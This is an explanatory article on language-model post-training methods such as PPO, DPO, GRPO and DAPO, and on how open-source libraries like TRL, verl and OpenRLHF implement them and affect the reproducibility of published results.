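# Open-source post-training libraries and the reproducibility of alignment research results

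## Post-training methods and the libraries that implement them

Post-training is the training a language model receives after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, match human preferences or solve tasks such as mathematics problems, and much alignment research proposes new ways to do this. Few researchers outside the large AI companies write their training code from scratch. Most use open-source libraries such as TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, whose contributors have reimplemented published methods. Comparing two published methods therefore often means comparing two pieces of library code. How well the comparison reflects the methods themselves depends on how closely the code follows the papers and how it handles details the papers leave out.

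### Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token. Its response to a prompt is called a completion.

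OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the sequence of stages that much later work copied. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, for 16 passes over the data. Measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, the model was overfitting after one pass, but further passes still improved human ratings, so OpenAI did not use that loss to select the model.

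Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct answer to write down. People find it easier to compare two answers, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such comparisons. They serve to train a reward model, a network that gives a completion a score. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers completion $y_w$ to completion $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

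$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. Adding the same constant to every score does not change this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary and each implementation has to set it. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human demonstrations had a mean score of zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's completions.

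In the last stage the policy generates completions, called rollouts at this point, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ziegler and colleagues did not maximize the raw score. They used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. Averaged over the policy's own completions, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. If the policy has come to give a completion twice the probability it had under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the deduction is $0.1 \times \ln 2$, about 0.07. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. In the 2019 experiments on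 continuing a passage in a given style, it also had to keep the text coherent, since the labelers for those tasks judged only style.

### PPO

The algorithm in both OpenAI papers was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Rollouts are costly, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch of them. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and further steps can push it a long way in a bad direction. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the damage with a clipped objective, which training maximizes:

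$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \,|\, s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \,|\, s_t)$$

For a language model, $a_t$ is a token and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated before it. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, so it equals 1 before the first update on each batch. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was than a baseline. PPO takes this baseline from a value model, a separate network that learns to predict the remaining reward. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$.

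With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of $+1$, a token whose ratio has risen to 1.5 has an unclipped term of 1.5 and a clipped term of 1.2. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.5, the terms are 0.5 and 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped 0.5, so the token still contributes a gradient, which can raise the ratio again. For a negative advantage, the two cases swap. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the ratio has already moved past the clipping range in the direction the advantage favors.

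The evidence for this design came from robotics tasks and video games. On seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 for $\epsilon = 0.2$, against 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. Without clipping or any penalty, the score was −0.39, worse than a random policy. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so these experiments could not settle whether 0.2 is a good value for a model with billions of parameters.

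### DPO

PPO with a reward model needs up to four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop two of them, along with all sampling during training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rests on a known fact about the KL-penalized objective, namely that its best possible policy has a closed form:

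$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible completion, so nobody can compute it. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

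$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \,|\, x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \,|\, x)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a completion, which is positive when the policy gives it more probability than the reference model does.

The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the preferred completion in a pair has log-probability −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, and the rejected completion has −51 and −50, respectively. The log-ratios are $+2$ and $-1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Then $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 = 0.554$. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The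 loss on this pair has therefore fallen modestly.

With $\beta = 0.5$ and the same four log-probabilities, the loss would be 0.201, so loss curves from runs with different values of $\beta$ are not comparable. For a given $\beta$, the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. If the log-probability of the preferred completion had dropped to −44 and that of the rejected one to −55, the log-ratios would be −2 and −5 and the loss would still be 0.554, even though the policy had become less likely to write the preferred completion. The DPO loss can therefore fall whether the preferred completion becomes more or less likely.

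In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue. The two methods share an objective in theory, but according to Liu and colleagues, their relative merit in practice depends on the amount of data, how well the policy can express the preferences, and how wrong the preference model is. A comparison could therefore favor either method.

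### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) goes back to sampling but does without the value model. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question $q$ the old policy writes a group of $G$ completions $o_1, \dots, o_G$, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The group supplies the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

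Every token of completion $i$ gets the same advantage. Training then maximizes the average over the group of a term $J_i$ for each completion:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} J_i\Big]$$

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] \Big\}$$

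The expression inside the minimum is the same as in PPO, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio, here for token $t$ of completion $i$. The objective averages over the tokens of each completion, using the factor $1/|o_i|$, and then over the group, using $1/G$. Several later methods changed this averaging. The KL term is part of the objective, whereas the OpenAI papers subtracted it from the reward.

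Suppose a GRPO group has four completions, one correct with reward 1 and three wrong with reward 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The formula does not specify whether "std" divides by $G$ or by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ gives a standard deviation of 0.433, and advantages of 1.73 for the correct completion and −0.58 for each wrong one. Dividing by $G-1$ gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. The difference is about 13 percent in this group of four but under one percent in a group of 64, the size that DeepSeek used. When all the completions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL term affects the update. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because it computes the advantage entirely by comparing each completion with the others.

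DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. DeepSeek updated the policy only once after each round of sampling. The current and old policies are the same at that update, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. These results are therefore hardly a test of the clipping.

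### The libraries

The line of open code begins with lm-human-preferences, research code for one set of experiments that OpenAI released alongside the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), which Hugging Face maintains, followed within a year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its repository to 27 March 2020. In an early description of the library, *TRL*, von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020) wrote that its PPO largely follows the structure of OpenAI's 2019 paper and code. They later based the library's DPO on its original implementation too. Ports like these can carry over details, good or bad, that are in the code but not in the paper.

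TRL has since grown into a general collection with more than 75 methods, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), and it can run on a single graphics processor (GPU). PPO, its original purpose, now has experimental status in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation, while the trainers for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO belong to the stable part. (A trainer is the library class that runs the training loop for one method.)

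Most of the other libraries were developed for training at large scale. trlX, an early one that its developers described in a 2023 paper, provided infrastructure for RLHF training. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, also described in a 2023 paper, packaged the whole RLHF pipeline for large models. OpenRLHF combined existing tools, using Ray to coordinate many machines, DeepSpeed for training, and vLLM for generation. vLLM is an inference engine, which generates text quickly and is separate from the code that computes gradients. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, name ease of use as OpenRLHF's main advantage. They describe verl as a framework for expressing workflows in which several models play different roles, with a choice of training and generation software. According to Hugging Face's comparison, verl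 has been tested on a model with 671 billion parameters.

NVIDIA built NeMo-RL for post-training across many GPUs. The Allen Institute for AI uses open-instruct to train its own openly released models, so the library is also a record of how they were trained. A group at Tsinghua University built slime for large reinforcement learning runs, closely integrating one training system (Megatron-LM) with one inference engine (SGLang).

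AReaL addresses a different bottleneck, the time GPUs spend waiting for the longest completions to finish. It runs generation and training at the same time. When new weights arrive, it interrupts unfinished completions and resumes them under the updated policy, so a single completion can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The PPO formula above assumes one old policy, so AReaL also changes the training objective. It uses decoupled PPO, which separates the policy that generated the tokens from the policy that the update is kept close to.

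Usage is hard to measure, and the two common indicators give conflicting results. The March figures below come from Hugging Face's release post, and the October figures come from *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), a study of how methods enter these libraries. Download counts are from PyPI, the standard index of Python packages.

| Library | GitHub stars, end of March 2026 | GitHub stars, 19 October 2026 | Downloads per month, March 2026 |
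|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 17,800 | 19,551 | 3.0 million |
| verl | 20,200 | 23,926 | 101,600 |
| OpenRLHF | 9,200 | 10,097 | 3,600 |
| slime | not given | 8,686 | not given |
| open-instruct | not given | 3,901 | not given |

TRL has about thirty times as many downloads as verl, though verl has more GitHub stars. Neither figure measures how many researchers use a library. PyPI's download counts include repeated installations by automated systems and omit copies cloned from GitHub or run from a container image, both common with the larger frameworks. TRL's total also includes installations that other software triggers. Unsloth (78,250 stars in October) and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, build on TRL's trainers, as do the reinforcement learning trainers of ms-swift. Open-r1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, also trains with TRL. Two papers that name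 different tools may therefore have used the same loss function, and a mistake in TRL could affect both.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and testing anew

People use the word "reproduction" for exercises that answer different questions. The narrowest is to rerun a paper's original code on the original data and models. Success shows that these materials produce the published numbers, but it does not rule out a bug in the code, since the rerun would repeat it. Even this exercise must allow for chance variation. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. They left error bars off their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty.

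Reimplementing a method means writing new code for it, as every library does. If the new code reproduces the result, the paper described the method well enough and the result does not depend on a quirk of the original code. If it does not, the new code may be wrong, or the paper may have omitted something that mattered. The undefined "std" in GRPO is a minor example of such an omission.

Researchers test a paper's claim on new models or data to find out whether the reported gain comes from the method or occurs only with one model and one dataset. Most readers care about this because they intend to use the method on their own models.

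When everything is public, a team can first rerun the original, then swap in its own code, and then change the model. Each step alters one thing, so a failure has few possible causes. Teams cannot do this with much of the founding work in alignment. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released, and its prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments. OpenAI's 2019 project was more open but is still only partly repeatable. Its main experiments used a model with 774 million parameters, whereas the public code works only with a 124-million-parameter version and omits the variant in which labeling continues during training. OpenAI released some of the human labels, but they apply to the larger model's completions.

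Collecting new labels does not reproduce the original data, because people often choose different labels. When Ziegler's team and its hired labelers each picked the best of four completions, they agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

Outside researchers trying to reproduce OpenAI's results usually have to change the code, the model and the data at once. Suppose a group trains an open 7-billion-parameter model with a library's PPO and sees no gain over supervised fine-tuning. The library may differ from OpenAI's code in some detail, the smaller model may respond differently, the preference data may be worse, or the original gain might have been narrower than it seemed. The group can't tell from this one experiment which of these explains the result. A practical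 solution is to check the library against whatever part of the original is public, even if that part covers only a 124-million-parameter model, before using it on new models.

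## How TRL turns a paper into a trainer

To check a library against a paper, a researcher needs to know which parts of the paper the library implements and where its settings come from. Hugging Face publishes much of this information for TRL in the *Paper Index*, a documentation page that links dozens of papers to the trainers that implement their methods. Most entries also list a few settings intended to match the paper's experiments, and some include warnings about what TRL leaves out.

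### From proposal to release

A developer normally prototypes a new method outside TRL, in a separate repository or a fork (a personal copy of TRL's code), according to *Experimental*, Hugging Face's documentation page on this process. Once the code is ready for early users, it moves into the package's `trl.experimental` module, and the developer adds tests, a short documentation page and an example. The method can move to the stable part of the library when its programming interface has settled and enough people use it or show interest.

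Contributors add code to TRL through pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting. One contributor opened a pull request to add PAPO, a method whose official code runs on verl. The pull request included a trainer, a configuration class and tests, and the contributor reported that the tests passed and that training ran on two types of accelerator. A maintainer asked the contributor to move the trainer to the experimental layer and, ideally, to mention it in the Paper Index. Passing tests and a working training run show that the code runs, but not that it reproduces the results in the PAPO paper.

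Many methods never get their own trainer. If a method changes only the loss or one step of an existing algorithm, contributors can add it as an option in the existing trainer's configuration. Hugging Face's documentation page *DPO Trainer* lists 15 values for the setting `loss_type`, most of them from papers that proposed an alternative to DPO. This makes losses easier to compare because the rest of the code is the same. However, any setting the user does not choose keeps the trainer's default, whichever paper the loss came from.

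### Stable and experimental code

With version 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, Hugging Face made different compatibility promises for TRL's stable and experimental code. The stable code follows semantic versioning, under which an incompatible change requires a new major version number, such as 2.0. Experimental code may change or disappear in any release, even one that only fixes bugs.

Hugging Face wrote in the version 1.0 release post that the stable part of TRL covered supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses the average reward of the other completions as the baseline for each one. Trainers have since been added to the stable part for KTO, which learns from individual completions that people liked or disliked, and for distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities.

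Hugging Face had two reasons for the split. Renaming an argument or changing a default in TRL immediately caused problems for users of Unsloth, Axolotl and other tools that depend on it. Researchers were also proposing methods faster than anyone could establish which ones worked. The maintainers expected TRL to become irrelevant within months if they refused immature methods, but putting all of them in the stable part would have broken other projects whenever an algorithm did not work as hoped.

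In TRL, "stable" describes the programming interface. Hugging Face decides whether to promote an experimental method to stable by weighing the work of maintaining it against how much people use it, and does not list reproducing the paper's results as a condition. The label therefore doesn't indicate how closely a trainer follows its paper. Experimental trainers are riskier to use because maintainers may leave bugs in them unfixed until the method becomes stable. Researchers who use one need to report the exact TRL version, since even the next patch release could change its behavior.

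The version can matter for stable trainers too. GRPO's KL penalty has an optional correction. Hugging Face's documentation page *GRPO Trainer* lists it as off by default at around version 1.6.0, while the Paper Index lists it as on by default at around version 1.10.0. If both pages are accurate, an unedited script that uses a KL penalty without setting this option computes a different penalty after an upgrade.

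### Few abstractions and deliberate duplication

TRL's maintainers repeat code across trainers where they expect the methods to develop in different directions, although programmers usually try to write shared code once. For example, the DPO and KTO trainers don't share an "offline trainer" class, even though both train on fixed datasets. Each extends a general training class directly and has its own code for assembling batches. Large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers are the same almost line for line.

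The history of reward models explains this preference. PPO for language models appeared to require a learned reward model, and then DPO worked without one. Training on mathematics and code brought rewards back, but often as a simple program that checks the answer. Hugging Face argued that a library designed around the original kind of reward model would have become outdated twice. TRL's maintainers had also tried a general abstraction, a "Judge" class meant to unify ways of evaluating completions. Hardly anyone used it, and it remained in the code mostly as a leftover.

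Duplication makes it easier to compare a trainer with a paper, because more of the method is in one place. A change to GRPO is also less likely to alter RLOO by accident, but maintainers have to copy each relevant bug fix by hand. If they fix an error in GRPO and overlook the same lines in RLOO, an experiment comparing the two methods will partly measure the error. Hugging Face addresses this by keeping the differences between similar trainers as small as possible. Its maintainers consider the duplication manageable, but they gave no figures on how often copies diverge.

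### Reading an entry in the Paper Index

The DPO entry contains four settings: the sigmoid loss, a batch size of 64, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.1$. A comment beside each one cites Appendix B of the DPO paper, so a reader can check all four quickly. Trust Region DPO updates the reference model during training. In its entry, the new reference model becomes a mixture of 60% of the current policy's weights and 40% of the old reference model's every 512 steps. Hugging Face also cites where the paper gives the interval and the mixing ratio.

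A value copied from a paper can still have a different effect in the user's setup. The DPO entry sets the batch size per device, so the total matches the paper's 64 on one GPU but rises to 512 on eight. A few entries explain how to reach the intended total, for example by accumulating gradients over several small batches before each update, but the DPO entry does not.

Entries can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, still labeled as under construction, linked the entry for EXO, a preference method, to a different method's paper. It also gave $\beta$ as 0.01 for Robust DPO. Contributors have since corrected the link and changed $\beta$ to 0.1, but anyone who had copied the old configuration would have trained with a tenth of the current value.

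### Where the index departs from the papers

Sometimes the paper itself does not contain the number that a user needs. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model describes a filter that drops a completion from the GRPO loss if the completion has a negative advantage and the policy has moved too far away from it. The test for the second condition is

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})} > \delta$$

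where each probability also depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek did not publish $\delta$ and suggests 0.5 as a starting point. At that threshold, the old policy gave the completion's tokens about 1.65 times the probability that the current policy does, taking the geometric mean. A threshold of 1.0 would allow a factor of about 2.7. A user who follows the suggestion gets DeepSeek's filter with Hugging Face's threshold.

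The GRPO entry also replaces supposedly missing values, although *DeepSeekMath* gives most of the main settings. According to a comment in the configuration, the paper does not specify its hyperparameters, so the entry uses values from the later DeepSeek-R1 paper. These are very different from the ones in *DeepSeekMath*.

| Setting | DeepSeekMath paper | GRPO entry in the Paper Index |
|---|---|---|
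| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | not set |
| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Completions per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Training batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 intended |

The last row also sets `steps_per_generation` too low. DeepSeek-R1's training run sampled 8,192 completions at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the entry uses a value of 16, but TRL counts these steps before gradient accumulation. With the entry's four completions per device and one device, TRL would generate $4 \times 16 = 64$ completions at a time and accumulate gradients over 128 small batches, or eight rounds of sampling, before each update. Reaching 8,192 completions and 16 updates per round would require a value of $16 \times 128 = 2{,}048$. The printed configuration therefore matches neither the DeepSeekMath experiment nor the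 R1 schedule quoted in its comment.

Some values in the index come from outside the paper. For Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a method for machine translation, the learning rate and its schedule come from the official code. For Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the KL coefficient of zero comes from a comment on a pull request to verl. Such sources can be more accurate than the paper, because code often records what the authors ran. But they are also easier to change or lose, and someone who reads only the paper would not know about them.

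GSPO also illustrates why settings must travel with the method they belong to. GRPO calculates a probability ratio for each token, whereas GSPO calculates one for the whole completion:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

GSPO's sequence-level ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a three-token completion with ratios of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, it equals $(1.2 \times 1.0 \times 0.9)^{1/3}$, or about 1.026. All three token ratios are within GRPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the sequence-level ratio is far above the upper limit of GSPO's range in the index, which is 0.9997 to 1.0004. Someone who switched TRL to sequence-level ratios but kept $\epsilon = 0.2$ would therefore get almost no clipping.

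TRL implements only part of the procedure for some methods. One example is ScaleRL, a recipe from a study of how reinforcement learning improves with more computing power. Hugging Face describes its ScaleRL configuration as a partial reproduction. The configuration covers the loss, an upper clipping limit, 16 completions per prompt, reward scaling over the whole batch, and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, but the entry does not list the missing parts. The entry for Importance-Weighted On-Policy Distillation is more useful because it lists the paper's settings that TRL's trainer lacks, including the clipping range and the number of passes over each batch.

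Other papers describe a process that spans several training runs. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization samples several solutions to each problem from the model, pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trains on the pairs with a combination of the DPO loss and the supervised loss. It then repeats the cycle with the newly trained model. TRL can compute the combined loss, but users have to program the cycle themselves and decide how many solutions to sample and how to pair them. Two groups using the same loss could easily make different choices.

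TRL has no dedicated trainer for REINFORCE++, which uses no value model and normalizes advantages over the whole batch. The index suggests approximating it by turning on advantage normalization in the RLOO trainer. RLOO subtracts the average of the other completions' rewards from each completion's reward. If four completions have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. Hugging Face's description of REINFORCE++ does not mention this leave-one-out step. Hugging Face also does not explain in the entry how much the approximation changes the method, so a poor result from it would be weak evidence against REINFORCE++.

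### The IPO and BCO entries

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with one designed to reduce overfitting to near-certain preferences. Its entry gives a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ and a batch size of 90, and cites Section C.1 of the IPO paper for both. That learning rate is 10,000 times the one in the DPO entry and 1,000 times the rate of about $10^{-5}$ that Hugging Face recommends for training adapters. Adapters are small added sets of weights that usually need higher rates than full fine-tuning.

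The entry omits the model and task for which the paper used these values. A rate suited to a small illustrative problem may not suit a language model, so the citation alone does not justify copying it. The entry also omits $\beta$, so the trainer's default applies.

The entry for Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) has a different problem. The formula in the index, $-\log \sigma(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l)))$, is exactly the DPO loss, with $h(y)$ again the log-ratio of a completion. The DPO trainer's documentation describes the `bco_pair` option differently, as a classifier that learns to assign 1 to preferred completions and 0 to rejected ones. In its simplest form, without any shift of the rewards, such a classifier has the loss

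$$-\log \sigma(\beta h(y_w)) - \log \sigma(-\beta h(y_l))$$

In the earlier DPO example with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss was the same for log-ratios of 2 and −1 as for −2 and −5, but the classifier loss rises from 1.243 to 1.272. The classifier loss penalizes the policy for making the preferred completion less likely, even when the rejected one becomes less likely by the same factor.

`bco_pair` probably does not compute the printed formula. The entry for Mixed Preference Optimization, a method for models that process images and text, combines the DPO loss with weight 0.8 and `bco_pair` with weight 0.2. If the two losses were identical, this combination would just be the DPO loss. The formula is also missing from the earlier version of the index, so a contributor must have added it later. This inconsistency in TRL's documentation does not establish an error in the training code. Readers who need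 the exact loss will have to check the BCO paper and the source code of the TRL version they use.

### DAPO as a worked example

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong introduced Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, a modification of GRPO for training models that reason at length. They had tried to match DeepSeek's result on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with the 32-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-32B. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%, below DeepSeek's 47%, while DAPO scored 50%. They built their code on verl and released it with their data.

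The paper reports how the score changed as each component was added. It names four main techniques, but the index counts five because it separates two ways of handling overlong completions.

| Component | AIME score after adding it | Setting in TRL's DAPO entry | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong filtering | 36 | `mask_truncated_completions=True` | Direct match |
| Clip-Higher | 38 | `epsilon=0.2`, `epsilon_high=0.28` | Same values, but no effect with the entry's update schedule |
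| Soft overlong punishment | 41 | `get_soft_overlong_punishment` with 20,480 and 4,096 tokens | Same lengths; the effect depends on the user's correctness reward |
| Token-level loss | 42 | `loss_type="dapo"` | Close, but with a different denominator |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | none | Not supported |

DAPO's overlong filtering excludes from the loss any completion that reaches the length limit before it finishes, since a sound solution may get a bad score only because it was cut short. TRL has an option that does the same.

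Clip-Higher raises only the upper clipping limit, from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before clipping removes its gradient. The DAPO team wanted the probabilities of unlikely tokens to be able to rise further, because models trained with ordinary GRPO soon produced nearly identical completions. TRL's entry has the right limits, but clipping can only take effect when the trainer updates the policy several times on the same batch of rollouts.

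In the paper, the team sampled 16 completions for each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates on the resulting 8,192 completions. The TRL entry leaves the number of updates at Hugging Face's default of one per generated batch, so the higher limit has no effect. On one device, the printed configuration also generates only 512 completions at a time, enough for 32 prompts. Setting `steps_per_generation` to 16 would restore both the 8,192 completions and the 16 updates, if the user does not also accumulate gradients. One update per batch may work just as well, but it is a different procedure, and the index has no warning about it.

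The soft overlong punishment lowers the reward gradually as a completion approaches the 20,480-token limit. The deduction is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at the limit, so a completion of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. TRL has the same two lengths, but the user has to supply the reward for correctness. In the paper, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer at the limit scores 0, still better than a short wrong answer. If the user instead gives wrong answers 0, both score 0, and training no longer favors the correct one.

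The paper's token-level loss divides by the number of tokens in all completions to one prompt, while TRL divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. Unlike the original GRPO objective, both give every token equal weight among the completions to a prompt. TRL's version also gives more weight to prompts with longer completions.

Dynamic sampling is the part of DAPO that TRL lacks. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of completions with identical rewards, and such groups become more common as the model improves. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, the chance that all 16 completions are correct is $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. At 99%, it is about 85%. DAPO discards prompts whose completions are all correct or all wrong and continues sampling until it has a full batch. TRL keeps the groups with identical rewards but logs their share of each batch as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

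The largest gain in the paper, from 42 to 50, came when the team added dynamic sampling, the component TRL doesn't support. A TRL run might not score exactly eight points lower, because the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the components, and the paper reports only one order. The team found that training reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling, so longer training without it might recover some of the difference. Still, a score of 42 from TRL's configuration would not contradict the paper, whose run without dynamic sampling scored 42.

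The omission also affects methods that build on DAPO. For example, one paper in the index describes training only on the 20% of tokens about which the model was least certain. Its main results used DAPO, so TRL's configuration for it also lacks dynamic sampling. Another library, ms-swift, supports the feature. According to its *DAPO* documentation page, it skips groups with identical rewards and samples again, up to a user-set maximum number of attempts.

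Researchers also drop components by choice. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), a paper on models that interpret very short drama episodes, reports using DAPO without dynamic sampling. When a paper mentions only DAPO and a library, readers cannot tell which of the five components were active or whether the update schedule allowed clipping to have any effect.

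## Which methods reach the libraries, and who adds them

Most published methods, unlike DAPO, never reach a library, so researchers cannot ask how faithfully a library implements them. Taiheng Pan of the University of Melbourne counted the methods that do in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, a single-author technical report dated 20 October 2026, with public data and code. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 1,598 papers proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models. By mid-October 2026, the methods from 37 of these papers (2.3%) had reached at least one of seven open-source libraries.

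### How Pan measured inclusion

The seven libraries are verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, slime, AReaL and Alibaba's ROLL. All have at least 2,000 GitHub stars, specialize in reinforcement learning for language models, and run their own training loop with a choice of algorithms. Four others, including open-instruct, also met Pan's criteria, but adding them would have raised the rate only to 2.4%.

A method counts as included once an implementation is added to a library's main branch, the shared version of the code that users install. Each library exposes its algorithms in a few known places, such as TRL's loss-type setting. Pan's program checked those places at every commit (a recorded change to the code) and recorded when an option appeared, disappeared or changed its default. The same method often has different names in different libraries, so Pan mapped every option to a catalog of 65 methods.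 For example, DAPO's Clip-Higher is `clip_ratio_high` in verl, `epsilon_high` in TRL and `eps_clip_low_high` in OpenRLHF.

This step found 28 of the 37 papers. Pan found the other nine by searching the libraries' files for the papers' arXiv identifiers and checking whether each citation accompanied an implementation. Pan would still have missed any method that a contributor added under another name and without a citation, so 37 is a lower bound.

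Pan also recorded how prominent each implementation is. A default is active in any run that doesn't change the settings, and a conditional default becomes active when the user turns on a related feature. Core options are algorithms that users can select, and switches modify the main algorithm. Experimental code and example recipes, which are outside the main path, rank lowest. Of the 37 papers, only DAPO has supplied an unconditional default, its token-level loss, which TRL has used by default since August 2025.

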